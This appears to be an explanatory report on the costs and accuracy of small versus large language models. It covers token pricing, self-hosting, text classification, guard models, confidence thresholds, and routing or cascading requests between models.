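Suppose the shop's agent needs thirty actions in the old warehouse program. Its first call sends 5,000 tokens, most of them tool definitions (Anthropic's set for operating a computer takes up about 4,500), and each later call adds 1,500 for a screenshot and command. Over the thirty calls it sends 802,500 input tokens, of which only 48,500 are new. Without caching, all that input would cost 8 cents at $0.10 per million tokens. With caching, the repeated tokens cost about 0.75 cents on GPT-6 Luna and 0.3 cents on Muse Ember.

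Either output or cached input can be the largest part of an agent's bill. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, about 90% of the tokens at low effort were cached input and under 4% were output. At the list prices of the open model Kimi K3, though, output made up 54% of the cost and cached input 27%. In Artificial Analysis's agent tests, cached input made up most of the cost. Kimi K3's output costs about 50 times as much per token as its cached input, the same ratio as for Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, so the difference probably comes from the kind of work. A buyer would have to measure the split on their own traffic.

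The effort setting can matter more than the choice between two cheap models. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 for the same drawing at low and at maximum effort. The low-effort drawing cost 0.09 cents and the maximum-effort one cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that thinking accounts for a median of 94.7% of the generated-token cost of reasoning runs, and considers this inefficient for routing, formatting and short answers. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a comparison in which the model with the lower listed price cost more in about a third of 336 cases.

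The bill also depends on how many tokens a model splits the same text into. On one long prompt, Willison measured 25% more tokens with Haiku 5.5 than with Haiku 4.5, close to Anthropic's figure of 30%. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026), a study of a home-automation system, compared Haiku 4.5 with another hosted model on identical prompts. The longest kind of prompt averaged 28,122 tokens on Haiku 4.5 and 20,921 on the other model. If Haiku 5.5 adds 25% to the Haiku 4.5 count, that prompt would cost about two thirds more on Haiku 5.5 than on the other model at the same price per token.

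That long prompt listed every device in the home, and the call site that used it accounted for 81% of the Haiku bill, compared with 0.5% for the call that worked out what the user wanted. Shortening the device list by a quarter would therefore save about as much as all the other calls cost combined.

Haiku 5.5 also becomes five times as expensive when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Anthropic applies the higher rates to the whole request and counts cached tokens towards the limit. Without caching, a prompt of exactly 100,000 tokens costs one cent, and one more token makes it five cents. A document that came to 80,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 may be over the limit on Haiku 5.5. The warehouse agent would exceed the limit at its 65th action, and the higher rates would apply from then on. GPT-6 Luna has a smaller increase that starts above 272,000 tokens, where Willison gives its rates as $0.20 and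 $0.75.

### The cost of wrong answers

A call that fails still costs money. In September, Willison twice asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a drawing at maximum effort. Both times the model used up its limit of 128,000 output tokens while it was still thinking and returned nothing, at $2.56 per attempt. A fairer measure than the price of a call is therefore the cost per successful task, which *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines as

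cost per successful task = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success

The formula follows because a model that succeeds at a task half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four. *Token Arena* (2026) uses a version for whole benchmarks, which multiplies the price per token by the number of tokens used and divides by accuracy.

On short calls, the expensive model is hardly ever cheaper per correct answer. GPT-6 Luna labels an email for a fortieth of the price of Opus 5.5, so it costs less per correct label unless it is right less than a fortieth as often. But this calculation assumes that each retry is an independent chance and that someone or something notices the failure.

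Retrying may not correct a model's errors, because a model that misreads a certain kind of complaint will probably misread it again. Suppose it always gets 90 messages out of 100 right and always gets the other ten wrong. Based on its average accuracy, it would need 1.11 attempts per correct label, but no number of retries will fix those ten. *Cost-of-Pass* computes the cost for each problem separately, so the cost is infinite for any problem the model never solves, whereas an average over the whole benchmark would hide those failures.

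When nobody notices the errors, there are no retries, and the errors themselves have to go into the sum:

cost per task = cost of the call + probability of error × cost of an undetected error

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the cheap model labels 92% of emails correctly and the expensive one 96%. The expensive call costs $0.0082 more and prevents an error in 4% of cases, so it pays for itself if an error costs more than $0.0082 ÷ 0.04, or about 20 cents. An employee paid $24 an hour earns that in thirty seconds. If putting a misplaced email in the right queue costs 50 cents of staff time, the daily totals for 10,000 emails are:

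- cheap model: $2.10 for calls and $400 for 800 errors, or about $402
- expensive model: $84 for calls and $200 for 400 errors, or $284

The model that costs forty times as much per call saves $118 a day. If both models had the same accuracy, or if a later step corrected wrong labels for free, the cheap model would save $82 a day instead.

Mistakes can cost more when a model acts. If shipping a second kettle by mistake costs the shop $30, an extra $0.0082 per call is worth paying even if it prevents only one such mistake in about 3,700 calls. An automatic check can change this result, because ordinary code can look up whether an order already has a replacement on the way, at almost no cost, and block the second shipment. Once the error is caught, the cheap model can try again or hand the case to a stronger one.

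### Running a model on one's own hardware

Small open models are free to download, so the main expense is the machine:

cost per task = cost per hour ÷ tasks per hour

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) calculates the cost of running Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre processor that rents for $2.50 an hour. When serving many requests at once, the processor can handle about 15,000 input tokens a second or generate about 3,000 output tokens, which works out to $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.23 per million output tokens. The paper describes this as roughly 65 times cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost $3 for input and $15 for output. The saving compared with GPT-6 Luna is only about 50%.

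Even that saving depends on keeping the processor busy. At these speeds, the 2,000-token label takes 0.14 seconds of processor time, so one A100 could produce about 617,000 labels a day, but the rent is $60 a day even if no emails arrive.

| Labels per day | Cost per label on the rented A100 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.006 |
| 100,000 | $0.0006 |
| 286,000 | $0.00021 (the same as GPT-6 Luna) |
| 617,000 (full capacity) | $0.0001 |

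At 10,000 emails a day, renting the processor would cost the shop 29 times as much per label as using GPT-6 Luna, and nearly as much as using Claude Opus 5.5. The shop could instead collect the emails and rent the processor for one hour each night, but that would cost $2.50 and wouldn't save money either.

Other estimates make self-hosting look even less attractive. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) puts the rent of one A100 at about $2,241 a month. To match an API price of $0.15 per million tokens, the GPU would have to process 14.9 billion tokens a month, but its measured capacity at 70% use was 288 million. That is only about 157 tokens a second when in use, which suggests that it served few requests at once, so the fifty-fold gap is probably too pessimistic for a well-batched service. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) varied the traffic and found that running Mixtral, an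 older open model, became cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1.5 to 2 requests a second. At five requests a second, it still cost $3.16 per million tokens, six times GPT-6 Luna's output price.

Buying a graphics card avoids rent, but the card can take years to pay for itself. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that an RTX 5090, a $2,000 consumer card, could take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to do so at a million tokens a day and January prices. The shop's 10,000 emails come to about 20 million tokens a day, which cost $2.10 on GPT-6 Luna. At that volume, the card would take at least two years and seven months to pay for itself, not counting electricity or maintenance time.

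Heavy use can make a company's own hardware cheaper than an expensive hosted model. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that handles on the order of ten million exchanges a year. It estimates annual costs of roughly $6 million for a proprietary model and $200,000 for the company's own hardware, excluding engineers' pay. The component that directs each exchange makes up to three calls, each with about 8,000 input and 200 output tokens. On GPT-6 Luna, thirty million such calls would cost $27,000. This estimate excludes the model that writes the replies and relies on an approximate number of exchanges. Still, a budget hosted model could well be cheaper than the company's own hardware, provided it does the job well enough.

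Price alone therefore seldom justifies renting or buying hardware for a small model. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* lists other reasons, including control over delays, customization, and rules about where data may be stored. Customization has become a stronger reason since OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new users. A model on the customer's phone is an exception because the customer has already paid for the hardware and the developer pays nothing per call.

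### How fast prices fall

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question. Prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years.

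A broader measure shows a slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared list prices across the whole market, adjusted for the models' ability, and found that they fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no decline in the final six months. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure is equivalent to a fall of 92% a year. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to get a result, counting the tokens used, while Zhu's index tracks the price per token of cheap and expensive models alike. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but had token counts from only one date, which is not enough to test Epoch AI's result.

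Zhu's data also end just before a price war among the cheapest models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported on July 30 that OpenAI was cutting GPT-5.6 Luna's prices by about 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. In September, OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna's input at half that, and in October Anthropic priced Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price. Google, however, plans to double Gemini 3.8 Flash's prices on January 1, 2027.

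Falling prices weaken the case for spending much effort on a move to a smaller model. Switching the 10,000 daily emails from Claude Opus 5.5 to GPT-6 Luna saves about $29,900 a year at current prices, leaving errors aside. That saving shrinks as prices fall if the company would otherwise adopt cheaper models of equal ability as they appear. If prices fall steadily by a factor of 13 each year, the switch saves at most $29,900 ÷ ln 13, or about $11,700, in total. At Zhu's 40% a year, the total is about $58,600. Either sum would pay for a few days of testing, but the lower one might not cover months of work on a custom model.

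A company gets these reductions only if it changes models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that, in a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, the price of a given level of ability fell by about 70% a year. Almost all of the fall came from new models, while the prices of existing ones hardly moved. A shop that stays with Claude Opus 5.5 would probably keep paying $84 a day for its labels. The shop can test each new model on a set of past emails with correct labels, so that set is likely to stay useful longer than any one choice of model.

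The price gap between cheap and expensive models has widened. Anthropic's Opus cost five times as much per token as its Haiku before this autumn's releases and now costs forty times as much, so a successful switch to the cheaper model saves a larger share of the bill. Low prices also make new products possible. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, French-Owen (2026) had models research and build a personalised page of the day's news. Mid-priced models of the previous generation cost about $1 a run, or $30 a month for each reader. GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 10 cents a run, and GPT-6 Luna costs at most half as much per token.

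## How well do small models classify?

The shop's email calculation assumed that a cheap model labels 92% of messages correctly and an expensive one 96%. Actual accuracy depends heavily on how many labelled examples the developer has to train on. A model too small to hold a conversation can match a frontier model if it is trained on thousands of them. When the developer has only a few, prompting a larger model usually works better, although a prompt can't convey labelling rules that nobody has written down.

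### Three ways to get a label

The fastest classifiers are encoders. An encoder reads the whole text at once and condenses it into a fixed-length list of numbers, which a small classification layer turns into a probability for each label. Because it doesn't generate text, it can't return a label that isn't on the list. BERT, the best-known encoder, has 110 million parameters in its basic version. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) tested a newer encoder, ModernBERT, on an Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre processor. ModernBERT classified 93 patent texts a second, or one every 11 milliseconds. Llama 3.2 3B, a small generative model with the same kind of layer attached, classified about two a second. In both models, the classification layer starts with random numbers and must be trained on labelled examples before it is useful.

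A generative model can classify without task-specific training, from a prompt that lists the labels. Before it writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software can pick the label whose first token is most probable, so the call takes one prefill and almost no decoding. This works directly only if each label begins with a different token, and "very positive" and "very negative" both begin with "very". *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tests two remedies on open models of up to 32B parameters. Replacing the labels with single letters kept the call to one step but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. Computing probabilities only at the points where labels diverge preserved accuracy. On the three datasets with the most labels, it also took 88% to 96% fewer steps than scoring every label in full.

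Hosted chat models seldom give customers usable versions of these probabilities, as Valdes Gonzalez (2026) points out in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*. Since September 2026, companies have sold typed decision models, which take a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer. The first was Jev, from TypeSafe, which does not disclose the model's size. Weisser and Lukassen (2026) timed 16 of these models in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*. The six most accurate took 0.26 to 0.60 seconds per decision, including network time. Claude Haiku 5.5 took 0.95 seconds and GPT-6 Luna took 1.51 seconds to write a short answer containing a probability. Both ran with reasoning switched off, although Willison had found no way to switch it off on Haiku.

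Letting a generative model reason before it answers is the slowest method, and it can make the labels worse. Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested four hosted models on classifying two sets of patents, with and without brief reasoning first. Reasoning lowered the score in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest drop was for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the range, whose score fell from 0.58 to 0.32 on one set.

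Reasoning can lead a model away from a dataset's labelling conventions. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) gives an example from BANKING77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 intents. Given the question "How do I locate my card?", a model that reasoned at length inferred that the card was missing and chose "lost or stolen card". Many people would agree, but the dataset's label is "card arrival", because similar questions in the training data concern deliveries. A model that reasoned less chose that label.

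### Trained small models against prompted large ones

Most of these comparisons use F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of the target messages that it finds).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that finds half of all complaints (its recall) and is right 80% of the time when it reports one (its precision) has an F1 score of 0.62. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. With more than two labels, researchers either average the F1 scores of the labels or calculate a single F1 from all the decisions pooled together.

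Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, tested whether models could tell which of four mental-health forums a Reddit post came from. The table lists the models' scores for the anxiety forum alongside results from Yousefiramandi and Cooney on patents and from Weisser and Lukassen on customers who want to leave a telecom provider.

| Task | Models trained on labels | Prompted models |
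|---|---|---|
| Patents, 5 classes | Llama 3.2 3B 0.86, ModernBERT 0.85 | Claude Opus 4.6 0.82, GPT-5 0.81 |
| Patents, 14 topics | ModernBERT 0.81, Llama 3.2 3B 0.79 | Claude Opus 4.6 0.75, GPT-5 0.65 |
| Anxiety posts | MentalBERT 0.83, Qwen2.5 3B 0.81 | Claude Sonnet 5 0.85, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.81 |
| Departing customers | Simple classifiers 0.62 to 0.65 | GPT-6.2 Sol 0.94, Claude Haiku 5.5 0.90, GPT-6 Luna 0.90, Qwen3.8-27B 0.90 |

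On the patents, the trained models beat every prompted one, including Claude Opus 4.6 with five worked examples in its prompt. With five classes, the lead is only about four points on 400 test patents, so part of it could be chance. Training is also less dependable than the table suggests. In Yousefiramandi and Cooney's main experiment, four of Llama 3.2 3B's eight training runs failed to produce a working classifier, and the averages exclude those runs.

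Training matters most for the smallest models. Without it, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.21 on the five-class patent task. Larger open models do much better from a prompt alone. In Cook and Song's tests over five datasets, Gemma 4 31B averaged 80% accuracy and Qwen3.5-9B averaged 75%, compared with 79% for Jev. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) describes ordinary language models as effective decision models "out of the box".

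For the anxiety posts, Huynh and Pham trained two 110M encoders, BERT and MentalBERT, on 29,558 posts and Qwen2.5 3B on 9,997. Claude Sonnet 5 beat the better encoder by 1.5 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, which Huynh and Pham class as a frontier model although it was OpenAI's cheapest, returned an answer outside the four labels for 15% of posts. Stronger models also do this, but less often. In *TRACER* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 150 intents to choose from and sometimes made up others, such as "pause_music".

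Trained models classify intents well if they have enough examples. The BANKING77 dataset has just over 13,000 questions, 3,080 of them for testing. A single encoder in *DeepOpen* (2026) labels 94.1% of the test questions correctly. *RuleChef* (2026) reports that encoders reach 86% to 87% with only ten training examples per intent, 770 in all. It also reports over 98% for a prompted large model, Kimi-K2, but on an easier test of 200 questions and 25 intents.

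*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) makes the widest comparison. It tests Jev, given instructions but no examples, against the original methods on 46 test sets from recent research papers. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46 sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's own labels. The table shows three of the results, on a scale of 0 to 100. The prompted models are the ones the original papers chose, so they are not always the strongest of their time.

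| Test set | Paper's own method | Paper's prompted model | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, requests to an assistant, 76 labels | 95.7 | 83.7 | 86.0 |
| HateXplain, hate speech, 3 labels | 64.0 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| LifeTox, toxic advice, 2 labels | 96.5 | 74.4 | 78.4 |

Valdes Gonzalez reaches a similar conclusion for sentiment and topic classification, using datasets with 25,000 to 560,000 training examples each. Encoders matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The speed advantage probably still holds, but the cost comparison predates this autumn's price cuts.

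### When to train and when to prompt

For a developer with fewer than about 100 labelled examples, prompting a model is usually a better choice than training one. Weisser and Lukassen cite a comparison by Pecher and colleagues in which trained models needed about 100 examples on average to match prompted ones, and sometimes thousands on yes-or-no questions. Weisser and Lukassen's own simple classifiers had about 250 examples and did much worse than prompted models. But they also cite a case where a classifier of the same type, with 189 examples, beat every prompted model, so the number of examples needed varies a lot between tasks.

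With 500 examples, the choice of model to train matters more. Šuppa and Kopčan measured how much of the gap between prompted Jev and each paper's own method they could close on 13 tasks. Encoders trained on 500 labels closed a median of 59% of the gap, and Qwen3.8-27B closed 97%. Using the same labels to rewrite the questions, without changing Jev, closed 72%. Companies with a lot of traffic can collect far more examples. The bank described in *Banking Done Right* (2025) trained its intent classifier on about 100,000, including abbreviated requests such as "tsfr 200 to bank acc".

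Labels often follow rules that aren't clear from their names, and a trained model can learn these rules from examples. Šuppa and Kopčan blame such rules for 18 of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short. In one hate-speech collection, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Adding the missing rules to the instructions raised scores by 2.5 points on average, so written rules help but don't replace examples. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports the same pattern. Prompting does as well as training on sentiment, which needs little explanation, but trained encoders beat most prompted models on topics and genres with specific guidelines.

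Prompting is better suited to labels that change often. If the shop adds "missing parts" to its list, it can edit the prompt the same day, while a trained classifier needs new examples and another training run. Long lists of labels are harder to handle, though. Jev reached a median of 87% of the original method's score with up to ten possible answers, but only 61% with a hundred or more.

Larger models classify ambiguous messages better, at least when examples are scarce. For example, "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" means that Swisscom loses a customer and Salt gains one. Weisser and Lukassen's simple classifiers got 51% and 60% of such cases right, little better than guessing, while Haiku 5.5 scored 94% and GPT-6 Luna 93%.

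Training on other decisions can weaken this ability. Mammoth-1, a decision model that the company Baseten built from Qwen3.5-27B, got 77% of these cases right, while the original model got 96%. General decision training can still greatly help a small model on other tasks. *Measure Before You Train* (2026) cites a developer's test in which such training raised a 9B model from 66% to 90%. But it also cites a community test of 56 sorting tasks in which an untuned 9B model beat all 14 decision models.

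A trained method can beat prompting even on long text. One of Šuppa and Kopčan's test sets requires a label for each sentence of a legal document. The trained method scored 77, Jev scored 52 when given the whole document, and the original paper's prompted model scored 8. Length can still rule out some encoders. The original BERT, for example, accepts at most 512 tokens.

### Screening messages for harm

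A guard model is a classifier that checks what users send to a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. It has to be fast because it adds to the delay before every answer, and it becomes a nuisance if it blocks harmless requests. Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested two guards, with 1.7B and 4B parameters, that their company, Exstill, trained for its proposed chip. They compared these with four open guards on 72,229 test items in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. F1 measures how well each guard finds unsafe content, from 0 to 100.

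| | Exstill 4B | Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama Guard 4, 12B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts, F1 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 75.8 | 86.3 |
| English replies, F1 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 68.1 | 80.8 |
| Prompts in the other five languages, F1 | 87.7 | 88.3 | 56.3 | 83.4 |
| Replies in the other five languages, F1 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 60.1 | 79.0 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, PHTest | 9.8% | 23.8% | 6.8% | 17.8% |
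| Harmless prompts flagged, OR-Bench hard | 7.2% | 82.2% | 10.6% | 90.5% |

The 4B guard stays within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard 4B, the strongest open guard in the test, and flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts. The prompts in the last two rows sound dangerous but aren't, so ordinary traffic would trigger far fewer false alarms. Size predicts accuracy poorly in this test. Llama Guard 4 is three times as large as the 4B guards but much less accurate, especially in languages other than English. The largest model, gpt-oss-safeguard, also scores below both 4B guards, even though it reasons about a written policy before each verdict.

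Exstill ran this comparison itself. Some guards have a middle category, "Controversial", that can count as safe or unsafe, and Exstill scored each guard on each benchmark using whichever reading gave it the better result. Both choices are reasons for some caution about gaps of a point or less, but hardly reasons to doubt the difference in false alarms.

A model the size of the 4B guard takes 39 milliseconds to write a 14-token verdict on the B300 processor. Exstill estimates that its unbuilt chip would take one millisecond. Neither figure includes network time or the time to read the message. A chatbot user wouldn't notice a 39-millisecond delay from a single check. The faster chip would matter more when the guard has to recheck a long answer every few hundred tokens, or when an agent waits for a verdict before every step.

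### Why most alarms about rare messages are false

Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of target messages than real traffic does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages belong to the target class, and the model correctly classifies 95% of those messages and 95% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 target messages | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 other messages | 495 | 9,405 |

The model raises 590 alarms, and 95 of them (about 16%) are correct. Its accuracy is 95%, but its F1 is only 0.28. On a test set split evenly between the two kinds of message, the same model would have an F1 of 0.95.

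The telecom scores need the same correction, because 39% of the test messages came from departing customers. If a model with an F1 of 0.94 has equal precision and recall, it raises a false alarm on about 4% of the other messages. In a chat service where 1% of customers want to leave, about one alarm in five would be correct.

Whether that matters depends on what happens after the model flags a message. The flags still save work if a person or a stronger model reviews them, because that leaves 590 messages to check instead of 10,000. But if every flagged customer automatically got a discount, most of the discounts would go to customers who had no plans to leave.

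Reducing false alarms does more for precision than finding the last few targets. For half of the alarms in the example to be correct, the model could flag at most about 1% of the other messages. Production systems can do much better. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite Anthropic's figure that 0.05% of harmless queries were refused over a month. At that rate, the example would have five false alarms instead of 495.

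### Confidence thresholds and abstention

A classifier that returns probabilities doesn't have to decide every case. The developer can set a threshold, let the software act on answers above it, and pass the rest to a person. Acting makes sense when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of handing the case over:

act if confidence > 1 − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of a mistake)

If having a clerk read an email costs 20 cents and misplacing it costs 50 cents, the threshold is 60%. If the mistake would instead waste $30 on a wrong order, the threshold is 99.3%.

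The rule assumes that the clerk makes no mistakes and that the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. The model's confidence also has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that is right 72% of the time and reports 72% confidence on every message is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

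Cook and Song had models rate their confidence on a scale from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident". These ratings differed from the models' accuracy by as little as 15 points on average, but ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 64% of the time. Token probabilities were off by about 22 points but ranked the answers correctly 76% of the time. Token probabilities are usually the better starting point, because a developer can correct general overconfidence by rescaling them with a small labelled sample, but rescaling can't fix a bad ranking.

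Two models with the same F1 can save different amounts of work. In Weisser and Lukassen's test, Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B all scored 0.90. If each handled only the messages it was most confident about and had to be at least 95% accurate on them, Haiku could classify 81% of the messages, Luna 78% and Qwen 59%. The difference comes from a few confident mistakes. Under the same rule, GPT-6.2 Sol could classify all the messages and the simple classifiers 38%. These shares are rough because the test had only 317 cases.

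The shares are also optimistic, since Weisser and Lukassen chose each cut-off using the same messages on which they measured the share. Guaranteeing an error rate on new messages lowers the share a model can decide. They cite Rafe and Das (2026), *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, in which Jev could decide only 53% of intent queries at a guaranteed error rate of 5%.

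Rounding also limits the use of very high thresholds. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so it can't return a probability of 99.3%. Šuppa and Kopčan found that this rounding broke one method, because Jev gave the true intent a probability of exactly zero in 1.8% of cases. High thresholds are also hard to verify. Even if a model makes no mistakes, it takes about 450 checked decisions to show with 95% confidence that it is right at least 99.3% of the time.

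A low probability means the model is unsure which of the available labels to choose, but a message may fit none of them. The shop's list therefore needs an "other" label, or the model will file a job application under whichever complaint it most resembles. Exstill's guards have a "Controversial" label for a similar purpose, which lets the operator send borderline content for review.

### When the messages change

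Trained classifiers and thresholds both rely on new messages being like old ones. Huynh and Pham simulated a change by deleting words such as "anxiety" and "depression" from the test posts. The F1 of the trained Qwen2.5 3B fell from 0.81 to 0.56, BERT's from 0.82 to 0.69 and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.81 to 0.72. In the original data, 69% of the anxiety posts contain "anxiety" or a variant of it, so training may have taught the 3B model to depend on that word. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models also differ in size and design.

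Real traffic seldom changes so abruptly, but customers do adopt new product names and complain about new faults. When they do, the model may make more errors without any visible sign. After the deletions, the 3B model returned fewer invalid labels (0.6%, down from 3.3%), but many more of its valid labels were wrong. Rafe and Das also cite earlier work showing that the confidence of such models is well calibrated on familiar text and less so on unfamiliar text. A confidence threshold that once kept errors below 5% may therefore no longer do so.

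Alarms can become less reliable even if the model's accuracy stays the same. If the target class in the earlier example shrinks from 1% of messages to 0.2%, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 16% to under 4%.

A company that runs its own encoder can keep the model fixed and return to an earlier version, as Valdes Gonzalez notes, so if its score falls, the cause must be a change in the traffic or in how people label it. With a hosted model, the provider may also have changed something. Either way, the company needs fresh labels to notice the drop. If the model is about 95% accurate, checking 400 randomly chosen automatic decisions by hand measures its accuracy to within about two points. The sample has to include the model's most confident answers, since nobody would otherwise review them.

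## Can a system tell which requests need a large model?

Systems can only partly tell which requests need a large model. The best routers cut costs by about a third with little or no loss of accuracy, mainly by recognising the kind of request, such as mathematics or code. They are much worse at identifying individual requests that only a stronger model can answer. Letting the small model try first gives the system more information, but the hardest requests then take longest.

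A router chooses a model before any answer exists. A cascade calls the cheap model first, checks the result, and escalates the request to a stronger model if the result looks inadequate. Developers need neither if they assign one model to each call site in advance.

### The arithmetic of trying the cheap model first

Every request in a cascade pays for the small model, and escalated requests pay for the large one as well. The same goes for time:

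average cost = small call + escalation rate × large call

average wait = small model's time + escalation rate × large model's time

Labeling the shop's emails costs forty times as much with Claude Opus 5.5 as with GPT-6 Luna. Suppose Luna takes one second per email and Opus takes three.

| Emails escalated | Cost of 10,000 emails | Share of the Opus-only bill | Average wait | Wait if escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
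| 10% | $10.50 | 12.5% | 1.3 s | 4 s |
| 30% | $27.30 | 32.5% | 1.9 s | 4 s |
| 60% | $52.50 | 62.5% | 2.8 s | 4 s |
| Opus only | $84.00 | 100% | 3.0 s | – |

The small model's calls cost only $2.10 in total, so the cascade stays cheaper than Opus alone until 97.5% of emails escalate. It loses its speed advantage sooner, because Opus costs forty times as much as the small model but isn't forty times slower. Once more than two thirds of emails escalate, the average wait exceeds the three seconds Opus takes alone. Each escalated email takes a second longer than it would with Opus alone, whatever the escalation rate.

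A router that sent the same emails straight to Opus would avoid the wasted small calls. At a 60% rate, that would save $1.26 a day, but using Luna itself as the router would cost $2.10. The main advantage of a router is speed. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) timed a range of routers on an Nvidia A100 and found that most chose a model in under 100 milliseconds. The two slow ones relied on an outside service to convert each request into numbers.

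These sums leave out errors, which made up most of the cost in the earlier example. There, Luna mislabelled 800 of 10,000 emails, Opus mislabelled 400, and each error cost 50 cents. Escalating 30% of emails at random would leave 680 errors, for a total of about $367 a day. If Opus corrected half of Luna's errors and made no new ones, a perfect selector would escalate only the 400 emails that Opus would correct, for a total of about $205, compared with $284 for Opus alone. The value of a cascade therefore depends on finding the requests that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right.

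### Four ways to decide

FrugalGPT, a 2023 paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, introduced cascades of language models. A cascade calls increasingly powerful models in turn and stops when a response passes a quality threshold. Two routers followed in 2024. Hybrid LLM predicts how difficult a request is and chooses between a small and a large model. RouteLLM learns to make a similar choice from records of which of two answers people preferred. Later systems base the decision on one or more of four signals.

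The simplest trained predictor converts a request into a list of numbers, finds the most similar past requests, and picks the model that did best on those. This requires someone to have already tested every model on the past requests.

A system can estimate the small model's confidence from the token probabilities the model already computes when it generates an answer. For example, it can average them or look at the least likely token. This signal is mostly limited to open models.

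A system can check the small model's output to tell whether a request needs a large model. Ordinary code can test whether an order number exists or a program runs. If there is no such test, a second model can judge the answer, but this requires another model call.

**A time limit.** If a small model is still working on a task after half an hour, it is probably stuck.

Some newer designs change when the handover happens or what follows it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes monitoring the small model's token probabilities as it writes, so the system can abandon a failing answer partway through. In *From Deferral to Learning* (2025), the strong model passes its strategies back to the weak one, so the weak model can handle more later requests itself.

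### A small model at the front door

A small language model can also act as the router. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (Johnson and Lee, 2026) tested four open models of 1.5B to 3.8B parameters. Each model read a request and chose one of six labels, such as "simple code" or "complex reasoning", and a fixed table would then assign a model to each label. The test had 60 prompts, ten per label, and the small models ran in 4-bit form on an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre processor.

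Before their second experiment, Johnson and Lee set a standard for production use: at least 85% of labels correct, and 95% of requests labelled within two seconds. The table combines results from both experiments.

| Model | Parameters | Correct labels | Median time | 95% done within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 40.0% | 0.79 s | 4.64 s |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 71.7% | 5.77 s | 6.36 s |
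| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 51.8% | 0.98 s | 1.54 s |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3B | 79.3% | 0.99 s | 1.17 s |
| DeepSeek-V3, hosted | 671B | 83.0% | 1.85 s | 2.30 s |

No model met the standard. Qwen2.5-3B was fast enough but not accurate enough, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3 narrowly missed on both speed and accuracy. Johnson and Lee conclude that small models already meet the cost and speed requirements for routing, but that their accuracy is 6 to 8 percentage points too low. They also stress that they tested only the labels and did not run the chosen models, so the experiment can't show whether a correct label leads to a good answer or a lower bill.

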